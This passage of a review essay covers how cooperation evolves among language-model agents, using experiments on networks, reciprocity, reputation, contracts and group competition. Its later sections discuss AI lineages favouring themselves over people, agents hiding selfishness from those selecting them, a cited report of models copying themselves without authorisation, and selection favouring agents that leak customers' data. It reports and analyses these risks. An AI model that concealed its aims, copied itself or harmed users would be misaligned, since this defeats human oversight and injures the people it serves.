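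The condition b/c > k did not apply to these agents because no strategies passed between neighbours. Cooperators could cluster only if the models' reactions to their neighbours produced clusters. In a separate test, GPT-4 and Claude did react to their neighbours, cooperating at high rates when all four cooperated and almost never when three defected. The experiment is evidence of how models from 2024 played, but it did not test what would happen if successful prompts replaced neighbouring ones.

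The same is true of more recent work by Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They put language models on the two networks from the human benchmark experiment, a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours. In a control condition, the links changed every round. The table shows average cooperation for people and for Llama 4, the model whose cooperation on the grid was closest to the human level among nine that the researchers tried:

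| | Fixed links | Changing links |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| People, uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4, grid | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% |

With fixed links, neither people nor Llama 4 cooperated much more on the uneven network than on the grid. Fixed links went with more cooperation in every row except Llama 4 on the uneven network, where they went with less. The agents saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, then made their own decisions, so a successful strategy did not automatically spread. Agents in *NetworkGames* (2025) don't inherit a neighbour's strategy either, because a language model with an assigned personality decides each agent's next move.

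*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, let prompts evolve. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on several networks, with strategies written in English, French or Hindi, and a program replicated and mutated the prompts over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks and swung between extremes on complete and star networks. Hindi populations drifted towards defection, and French ones fluctuated most.

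The complete network and the star are also the two networks on which, in theory, selection can never favour cooperation in a single donation game. They were the exceptions in the experiment, where more cooperative agents generally had higher fitness. This agreement is suggestive, but the theory requires copies to replace neighbours, and the study's abstract does not specify whether they did. The game was also repeated, so prompts that led agents to return cooperation could have succeeded without any benefit from the network structure.

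de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, built partial copying into their agents. Each of 40 agents has a numerical tendency to cooperate, which changes through Fermi learning from neighbours, the agent's own past payoffs and advice from a language model. Neighbours therefore influence one another's strategies, but agents do not inherit prompts. Cooperation peaked at 80% and recovered within eight steps after the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect. When the language model alone controlled the updates, cooperation levelled off at 55% and did not respond to the disturbance.

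Small-world networks, which combine tight local clusters with a few long-distance links, produced the most cooperation in this experiment. Scale-free networks produced more unequal payoffs, even though each agent's score was the sum of its payoffs, which should help hubs that cooperate.

The networks probably do not explain the high cooperation. Rand and colleagues give an equivalent of b/c for prisoner's dilemmas whose payoffs do not reduce to a single b and c. With de Curtò and de Zarzà's payoffs, this ratio is only 2.3, while agents in the small-world network have six neighbours on average. At that ratio, even competition for vacancies would not favour cooperation under weak selection, and Fermi learning is even less favourable. The agents' own reinforcement and the language model's advice are more likely causes. A well-mixed control with the same update rule would show how much the network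 contributed.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) uses pairwise imitation to spread strategies among language-model agents, so such copying is practical. But restricting that imitation to neighbours would not create the advantage that Ohtsuki and colleagues found. A more direct test would place agents with fixed cooperative or defecting prompts on a ring and vary only the rule for where copies are placed. With the 50-agent ring described above, the predicted difference is large enough to detect in a few dozen runs.

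## Repeated encounters and reputation

Relatedness, groups and networks help cooperators by bringing them together. Cooperation can also survive in a well-mixed population when agents meet more than once, because an agent can stop helping a partner that gave nothing in return. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. In indirect reciprocity, an agent decides whether to help based on how the partner has treated others.

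### Tit-for-tat against constant defection

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Suppose two agents play the donation game, and after each round there is a probability w that they play another. The match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and the average payoffs for the whole match are:

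| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| Constant defector earns | b | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout, whereas a defector can exploit tit-for-tat only once. A rare defector among tit-for-tat agents therefore does worse than they do if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed 1/3 for repeated encounters to sustain cooperation. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

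The condition tells us when reciprocators can keep defectors out, but getting started is harder. A lone tit-for-tat agent among defectors loses c in every match and never gets it back. If a share x of a large well-mixed population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, tit-for-tat's lead is

xw(b − c)/(1 − w) − c.

With w = 0.8, or five rounds on average, this is positive only if tit-for-tat agents already make up more than 12.5% of the population.

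Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes poorly. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another accident stops them. Over a long match with occasional errors, they cooperate only about half the time. Strategies that sometimes forgive a defection avoid this. In a very long match with b = 3 and c = 1, a strategy can forgive up to two-thirds of defections before an opponent does better by always defecting.

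### The same condition for reputation

Now suppose that agents never meet the same partner twice, but a donor knows the recipient's past behaviour with probability q. Discriminating agents help everyone except known defectors. In a population of such agents, each receives b and pays c equally often, so it averages b − c. A rare defector pays nothing and receives b only from donors that do not know its record, so it averages (1 − q)b. The discriminators do better if

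q > c/b.

Vallinder and Hughes describe a further difficulty with reputation. When there are no defectors, agents that help everybody do as well as discriminators and can become common by chance, after which defectors can return. Also, an agent that refuses to help a defector may look like a defector itself. With only two reputations, good and bad, eight kinds of social norm can keep cooperation stable. Under all of them, a good agent that refuses to help a bad one keeps its good reputation, so observers need to know something about the recipient as well as the donor.

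### Why large and anonymous populations are harder

Both conditions become harder to meet as a population grows. Suppose a program pairs all N agents at random each round, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Two agents that have just met will meet again with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1(N − 1)). Suppose also that each agent knows the records of at most ten others.

| Population size N | Chance w of meeting the same partner again | Chance q of knowing a partner's record |
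|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 100% |
| 12 | 45% | 91% |
| 20 | 32% | 53% |
| 100 | 8% | 10% |

With c/b = 1/3, direct reciprocity already fails with 20 agents, although each plays ten rounds on average. Reputation fails with more than 30 agents.

If an agent cannot recognise its partner, repeated meetings do not help either, because it has nobody in particular to reward or punish. A public register of past behaviour could keep q close to 1 in a population of any size, but only if agents cannot easily abandon a bad record. Software agents may be able to do this by taking a new name.

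Interacting with several partners at once causes similar trouble. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing also hurts the members that did contribute, which is why conditional strategies need so many more like-minded partners in groups of 64 than in groups of 4. Even in separate two-player games, an agent may let its experience with one partner affect how it treats another. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that this makes reciprocity harder to sustain, especially in densely connected populations. Tit-for-tat cannot correct the problem, so agents need more forgiving strategies.

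### A little assortment goes a long way

Reciprocators struggle to get started because they rarely meet one another. Suppose the matchmaking program from the section on relatedness pairs an agent with a copy of itself with probability r and otherwise at random. A rare tit-for-tat agent then earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in a fraction r of its matches and loses c in the rest. The defectors around it earn almost nothing. Tit-for-tat spreads from rarity if

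r > (1 − w)c/(b − wc).

With b = 3 and c = 1:

| Chance w of another round | Average rounds | Share of tit-for-tat needed with random matching | Relatedness r needed to spread from rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Never enough | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.5% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 0.05 |

Agents that cooperate unconditionally need r above 1/3 in every row, because longer matches multiply their gains and losses by the same factor. When matches average ten rounds, tit-for-tat needs only about a seventh as much assortment.

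Assortment also helps reciprocators persist once they are established. With w = 0.8 and random matching, defectors can invade a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators if unconditional cooperators make up more than 58% of it. With assortment of r = 0.1, this threshold rises to 68%, and above r = 1/3 defectors cannot invade any such mixture.

Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues studied repetition and population structure together in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012). They let mutation produce any strategy that a finite automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, can carry out, rather than choosing a few strategies in advance. Repetition alone did not keep cooperation stable, because some mutant eventually opened the way to defectors. Adding a small amount of population structure led to high average levels of cooperation. This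 is relevant to language-model agents because rewriting their prompts can also produce strategies that the experimenter did not foresee.

Agents can create assortment themselves by choosing whether to stay with a partner. *Repeated games with partner choice* finds that more cooperation evolves when agents may leave a partner, although leaving also lets a defector escape punishment. Suppose half of a large population are reciprocators and half are defectors. After one round of random matching, pairs of reciprocators stay together and all other pairs split up and find new partners at random. In the next round, two-thirds of the reciprocators' partners are reciprocators, compared with one-third of the defectors' partners. The difference between these fractions is the relatedness at this trait, which has risen from 0 to 1/3.

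### Evolving strategies in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes's experiment appears to be the first to apply selection to language models' strategies in a game about reputation. Each agent starts with 10 units and alternates between giving and receiving over 12 rounds. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. Donors see how much of its resources each recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. No two agents meet twice in a generation, which rules out direct reciprocity.

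Conditions favored indirect reciprocity because donors almost always knew their recipient's latest donation, so q was close to 1, well above the c/b of 1/2. The 12 agents were paired at random, so cooperators did not benefit from assortment. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived.

Five runs with each model gave very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations became richer in three runs because donations increased, but failed to establish cooperation in the other two. GPT-4o's populations became slightly poorer in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results varied, and some increases later collapsed. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by about 4.4% per generation for Claude and 1.2% for Gemini, and fell by about 1.7% for GPT-4o.

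Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations of Claude agents have a tipping point. The first generation donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. The theory of reciprocity predicts this pattern, but even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the three most generous starts were also the three successes.

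The effect of selection is uncertain because the experiment had no neutral control. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias in how new agents rewrite strategies, which could have produced the trends without selection. Survivors were more generous than the agents that were eliminated in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two of GPT-4o's. This may reflect selection for generosity, but six is close to the number expected by chance.

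In one variation, donors saw only one step of the record instead of three. Claude's improvement became smaller and Gemini's disappeared, so information about the recipient's own partners probably helped. In another, Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters and on average ended up richer than without the option. Gemini's did so in 14% and ended up much poorer. Among 12 agents, weakening a rival benefits the punisher only if the punishment destroys more than 11 times what the punisher spends, so this punishment could be worthwhile only if it changed how agents behaved later.

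### Written strategies in very long matches

Later experiments used direct reciprocity. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, and turned them into code. In a population of 12, each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a new strategy of that kind for every match. The program repeatedly replaced a random agent with a copy of an agent chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff. The run ended when all agents had the same attitude.

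In each round, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns nothing. Reciprocity should do well over 1,000 rounds, and it did. When populations started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 4% with Claude, compared with the 33% expected if payoffs made no difference. The neutral strategies behaved much like the cooperative ones, and both broadly followed tit-for-tat.

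Populations that began with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral show the tipping point more directly. From the average scores in matches between the attitudes, one can calculate what each type earns in this starting population:

| | Aggressive agents earn per round | Cooperative agents earn per round | Runs that end all-aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.94 | 1.94 | 66% |
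| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.84 | 36% |

ChatGPT-4o's population starts almost exactly at its tipping point, and aggressive agents take over about as often as expected from their initial two-thirds share. Claude's aggressive strategies exploit others less effectively, so its cooperative and neutral agents usually recover from a bad start.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. For the most direct of three prompt styles, the table gives the percentage of runs that ended all-aggressive. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite.

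| | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If payoffs made no difference | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

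Across all three prompt styles, cooperative agents won most often from an equal start in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Errors increased aggressive takeovers in all twelve. Errors matter because they greatly reduce the reward that cooperators get from meeting one another. With the Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies, they lowered the average score between two cooperative agents from about 3 to about 2.1, close to the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat agents would average with errors.

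These results seem to conflict with Willis and colleagues' larger 2026 simulations, in which cooperation did badly. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the size of the population explains the difference. Another likely reason is that the games differ. In a 1,000-round match between two players, a reciprocator loses little by testing its partner and can withdraw cooperation from that partner alone. In a 20-round game with 3 or 63 others, it has less time and cannot single anyone out.

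Each model's result also rests on one library of 75 strategies for each prompt style. The 500 runs reliably show how selection acts on that library, but a new library from the same model might do better or worse. Each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so coding skill may explain some of the differences between companies.

### When the match may end at any moment

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied w directly. The language models chose every move themselves and were told the probability that the match would end after each round. They played against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each type of player began with two copies. Selection took place four times, and each time, types that had scored above average could gain copies.

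With the same payoffs as in the previous experiment, tit-for-tat can resist constant defection if w, the probability of another round, is above 1/2. The researchers tested ending probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, and only 75% puts w below 1/2.

| Chance that the match ends | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini, out of 24 | Final copies of GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
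| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When the match was likely to end at once, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took over most of the population. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out. Selection acted on whole models in this case, and Gemini replaced GPT-4o mini, which does not adjust to the likely length of the match as Gemini does.

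The stability at 25%, where no type gained or lost a copy, is weaker evidence than it looks. The program rounded to whole agents, so a type with two copies had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

The models' ranking by cooperativeness changes from one experiment to the next. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game and the most cooperative in these tournaments. Among the newer models in the table of aggressive takeovers, the two from Google differ more from each other than Gemini 2.5 Flash does from Claude. The company that made a model is therefore a poor predictor of which lineages would spread in a new game.

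### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of ways to support cooperation. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, with each model told to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

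The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repeated play, the same partners continued with a probability of 0.8 after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round but could see one another's recent records. The other two mechanisms work in a single game:

- A mediator acts for any player that delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so that nobody loses by delegating.
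- A contract makes payments depend on what the players do. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 3, the partner it exploits 0, and two cooperators 2 each. If a lone defector must pay its partner more than 1 point, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

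| Mechanism | Equal mixture of the six models | After selection among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among self-interested players. Contracts and mediators worked best in the initial mixture, and changing partners removed much of the benefit of repeated play. With reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. Longer records reduced cooperation, whereas they had increased it in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. The two experiments used different games, models and instructions, and in *CoopEval* no strategies evolved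 to use the extra information.

The right-hand column comes from a calculation that increases a model's share whenever it earns more than the average. Selection removes the few remaining cooperators when there is no mechanism, but under repeated play, contracts or mediators it removes the models that handle the mechanism badly. This is good evidence that selection on individual payoffs can favour cooperation when the rules make it profitable. However, the calculation includes only six fixed models, so no mutant that had learned to exploit the winner could arise.

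### Repeated play combined with competing teams

Some theorists have proposed that repeated interaction and competition between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this idea with groups of six agents that all ran the same model. In one condition, every agent played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against every other. In another, the agents were in two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the combined condition, they played against both their team-mates and the other team. The researchers tested three small models and ran each condition five times per model.

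The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves over all rounds, with the percentage in the first round against a new opponent in brackets:

| Model | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 (27) | 23 (26) | 32 (39) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21 (29) | 13 (29) | 43 (43) |
| Cogito 14B | 50 (61) | 59 (71) | 55 (65) |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly with their team-mates. Cogito cooperated most under team competition alone, but it scored lowest on the researchers' questions testing understanding of the game.

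Competition between teams came from the agents' instructions. Agents under repeated play alone were instructed to seek the highest personal score, those under team competition the highest group score, and those in the combined condition both. The program never copied or removed an agent, whatever its team's result, so no lineage was under selection.

The instructions can explain why team-mates cooperate, without any evolution. When two team-mates play each other, their team gains 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants the highest team score should therefore cooperate with a team-mate even in a single round, whatever the team-mate does. In a single round against a member of the other team, it should defect.

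The comparison is also hard to interpret. Matches under "team competition only" could last several rounds, so all the conditions involved repetition. And 6 of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between team-mates, compared with none under team competition alone, so average cooperation could rise simply because agents sometimes played team-mates. First-round cooperation is more interesting, because agents did not yet know their opponent's team. The increases for Qwen3 and Phi-4 are suggestive, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly with those for repeated play.

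### Separating reciprocity from population structure

Experimenters can easily mistake the effects of repeated play for effects of population structure. Dividing a population into small groups usually changes both relatedness and how often agents meet the same partners, so either may explain a rise in cooperation.

The predictions for rare cooperators among defectors show how to tell these apart. With b = 3, c = 1 and matches that last either one round or five on average, a rare cooperator's average lead per match is:

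| Cooperator's strategy | Random matching | Relatedness r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any, one round | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperates, five rounds | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Tit-for-tat, five rounds | −1.0 | +1.2 |

Only tit-for-tat in related pairs spreads. An experimenter who compared only the two cells in the bottom row would attribute this to population structure, and one who compared only the two lower cells in the right-hand column would attribute it to reciprocity. Experimenters need all the cells to see that cooperation depends on both.

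One-shot games remove direct reciprocity, provided that agents keep no memory of earlier games and see no record of their partner. The experimenter can keep the number of games per generation the same so that scores are no noisier. If a grouping still favours cooperation, reciprocity is not the reason. Language models that choose their own moves are poorly suited to this test, because recent ones nearly always defect in one-shot games, which leaves almost no variation for selection to act on. The population needs to include prompts or programs that reliably cooperate as well as ones that defect.

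Hiding identities preserves the pattern of meetings but prevents agents from treating partners according to their past behaviour. Hiding names is not enough when an agent always plays the same neighbour, because it can recognise the neighbour by position. The experimenter must then also hide the results of earlier rounds. In Vallinder and Hughes's schedule, no two agents meet more than once, which rules out direct reciprocity but still lets reputation affect decisions. A control without the donation records would remove the effect of reputation too.

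If the repeated game has to stay as it is, the experimenter can use the test suggested earlier for groups of four and make every strategy unconditional while keeping the average rate of cooperation the same. This doesn't change the effect of relatedness, so if cooperators lose their advantage, that advantage depended on conditional behaviour.

It also helps to vary the grouping while keeping the population size fixed, because a small population by itself favours defectors. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) does this in a model that compares reciprocity in a divided population with reciprocity in a well-mixed one of equal size.

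## When cooperation inside a group harms those outside it

The conditions for cooperation set out so far include only an act's effects on the actor and on other members of the population. An agent's users and the owners of the websites it visits carry no heritable prompt and leave no copies, so neither Hamilton's rule nor the Price equation has a term for them. Harming them slows a lineage's spread only if it reduces the number of copies the lineage leaves.

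### Harm to people outside the population

Suppose that agents work in teams and can help their team-mates by sharing what they have learned. Agents of one variant share only their working methods, which gives the team a benefit of b = 3 and costs the agent c = 1. Agents of another variant also share their customers' private data, which makes their help slightly more useful and raises b to 3.5. The customers never find out. If R is relatedness to the whole team, each variant's lead over agents that share nothing is Rb − c:

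| Relatedness R | Shares methods only | Also shares customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.75 |

At R = 0.3, only the harmful kind of cooperation spreads. At R = 0.5, both kinds do better than sharing nothing, and the harmful kind does best. An experimenter who raised R from 0.2 to 0.3 and measured only how much team-mates helped one another would report a success, even though the cooperation that spread harms outsiders.

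The customers' losses, however large, don't change the results in the table unless they affect how often agents are copied. At R = 0.5, the variant that shares data leads the other by 0.25, so it would lose its advantage if complaints reduced the number of copies each such agent leaves by more than 0.25 on average. The penalty can be much smaller than the harm to customers, as long as it exceeds what the lineage gains by causing that harm.

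Customers who find out can at least take their business elsewhere, but bystanders usually don't have that influence. For example, the operators of small code-hosting sites that went down under traffic from data-gathering programs had no say in whether anyone kept using those programs.

Selection can also harm users when agents do not cooperate. In one version of their simulated market, Pilgrim and colleagues paid agents 100 units for every answer, right or wrong, and charged them one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that starts with 1,000 units goes bankrupt in the fifth round if it writes 309 tokens per answer, the first-round average, but lasts until the seventeenth if it writes 160. Over 25 rounds, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, far below its final level in the neutral control.

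No agent could have decided to cheat its users, since none knew how the market paid. Prompts that discouraged agents from writing out their working survived because they saved tokens, but they also produced wrong answers. This is strong evidence that selection can destroy a quality users need when that quality has no effect on copying. A real buyer of arithmetic would soon notice the errors, but buyers of work that is harder to check might not.

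### Harm to rival groups

When groups compete, a group can get ahead by improving its own score or by lowering a rival's. Suppose a program copies m equally successful groups in proportion to their scores, and one group considers an act that would cost it C and cost one rival H. The act increases the group's share of the copies if

H/(m − 1) > C.

Selection favors sabotage between groups under the same condition as spite between individual agents in a small population. If only two teams compete, the sabotage must harm the rival more than it harms the saboteurs. Among 20 teams, it must do more than 19 times as much harm to a rival as to the saboteurs.

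Sabotaging a rival group is also a public good within the saboteur's group. Every member benefits from a weaker rival, but only the saboteur bears the burden, so the high relatedness and group scoring that sustain other contributions also sustain sabotage.

### How altruism and hostility can evolve together

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked how people could have evolved to be generous to their own group and hostile to others, when each trait seems to leave its bearer with fewer offspring. Individuals in their model are either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Offspring inherit the two traits independently. Only parochial altruists fight, because other altruists are tolerant and non-altruists will not risk their lives for the group.

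The main simulation has 20 groups of 26 individuals. Each generation runs as follows:

1. Each group meets another. The chance that they meet peacefully is the product of their shares of tolerant members. In a peaceful meeting, a tolerant individual gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group.
2. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid costly conflicts. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the side with more fighters wins, the losers also lose a fraction of their survivors equal to 2.5 times that difference. Otherwise, the war is a draw.
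3. Offspring of the winners fill the empty places.
4. Altruists pay 0.01 each into a public good, which doubles in value and benefits all members equally.
5. Members pair at random within their group and reproduce according to their payoffs. Each of the offspring then has a 25% chance of moving to a random group.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are fighters, and everyone else is tolerant. When the groups meet, the encounter is hostile 76% of the time and leads to war 15% of the time. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's members who survived the fighting die, and the winners' offspring replace them.

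In peacetime, an altruist loses about 0.009, net of its own share of the public good, and a parochial individual misses gains of up to 0.026. Every group has a fixed size, as in Taylor's model, so peaceful groups cannot make up for these losses by growing. War changes this by opening places in the losing group.

The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states:

| | Parochial altruists | Hostile meetings |
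|---|---|---|
| Mostly peaceful | 4% | 24% |
| Mostly warlike | About two-thirds | About three-quarters |

The simulated population in Choi and Bowles's model could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the rate they cite from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread without the other.

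A fighter would leave more offspring if it became tolerant or stopped being altruistic, even though its group would then be more likely to lose. Fighters spread anyway because wars mostly occur between unequal groups, and the group with more fighters tends to win. The benefits of a fighter's sacrifice therefore go disproportionately to other fighters. War creates this assortment even though individuals mate at random within their groups and often migrate.

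Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced both war deaths and the share of parochial altruists. The same two changes also make ordinary cooperation harder to sustain. So if agents can harm rival groups and replace them, an experimenter who uses small groups and little migration to encourage cooperation also creates conditions that favour conflict.

The main objection is that the model shows only how these traits could have evolved. Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence for the genes they assume, and that any conclusion about people today would require a model with cultural learning. They also assume part of the link between altruism and hostility, since tolerant altruists in the model do not fight even when another group attacks. The model therefore cannot show whether groups that trade peacefully but defend themselves would have done better.

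Some of the assumptions are easy to reproduce with software. For example, when a company replaces its least productive team of AI agents with copies of its best one, the winners take the losers' places. The company can still prevent this kind of war by ensuring that teams cannot affect one another's results.

### Would AI agents side with one another against people?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish AI agents, and that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature will not protect people. Kin selection would make AIs favour one another. All-AI teams would beat teams that included people, unless the people added something useful. Reciprocity would last only as long as people had something to offer.

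The argument from reciprocity follows from the condition for tit-for-tat. If an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to help a person who can return only 1.1, the chance of another round must exceed 91% for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. If the person can return less than the agent gives up, tit-for-tat can't sustain it over any number of rounds. But for now people decide which agents to copy, so they have something very valuable to offer an AI lineage.

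The argument from kin selection is weaker. Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's condition, putting the ratio of cost to benefit above relatedness instead of below it. This error does not affect the point about people, who cannot pass on the inherited trait because they do not carry it. But the argument does not show that AIs would favour AIs in general. Sharing a model does not make two agents kin when selection acts on their prompts, so kin selection would lead an agent to favour its own lineage over both other AIs and people. It would favour solidarity among all AIs only if they competed with people for the same places, because another AI would then be more closely related than the average competitor.

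Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, question whether AI systems face the kind of selection that produces selfishness. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many docile and obedient animals because breeders removed the aggressive ones. They think it matters who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to release or drop, and they have reason to reject systems that seem selfish or deceitful. Developers also design new versions deliberately, while natural selection mostly works on small random changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, likewise expects AI evolution to differ radically from biological evolution, because AIs that design their own successors will not vary at random.

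An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They argue that natural selection could be responsible for deceptive selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without designers acting against it. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing and competing without human supervision would be a grave danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry also grants that Darwinian selection can make software, as well as living things, selfish and aggressive.

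Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that some models have already copied themselves without authorisation, an ability they do not attribute to evolution but which could let models escape the breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeding and open evolution useful, but say it will be hard to apply in regulation without measurable thresholds.

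Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding is a good reason to doubt that selection must make AI selfish, but it is less reassuring about harm that the breeders do not notice or do not mind. They acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Similarly, a customer who keeps an assistant because it gets quick results may unknowingly be selecting for harm to others. The market that charged by the token had this weakness too, because which agents survived depended on its rules, with no check on their answers.

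### Language models that favour their own group

Language models can favour their own group without any selection. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. The agents then made one-off decisions in which they could also keep points for themselves. Chen measured favouritism in these decisions as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus those it gave to an outsider.

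When agents had no history and could keep points, the group names alone produced a typical difference of about two points between what an agent gave its own group and what it gave the outsider. Seeing the ten rounds of play increased this difference in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models tested. GPT-5.6 Terra's difference rose from about two points to the maximum of ten, which means it gave everything to its own group and nothing to the outsider.

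To find out why, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. The table shows favouritism in five of the models, with negative numbers where agents gave more to the other group:

| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Agent's own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
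| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most models followed whatever norm they had seen, including one that favoured outsiders. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. In another script, each group favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been mean to it and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models then gave more to the outsider. When the other group attacked, favouritism rose in some models and fell in others.

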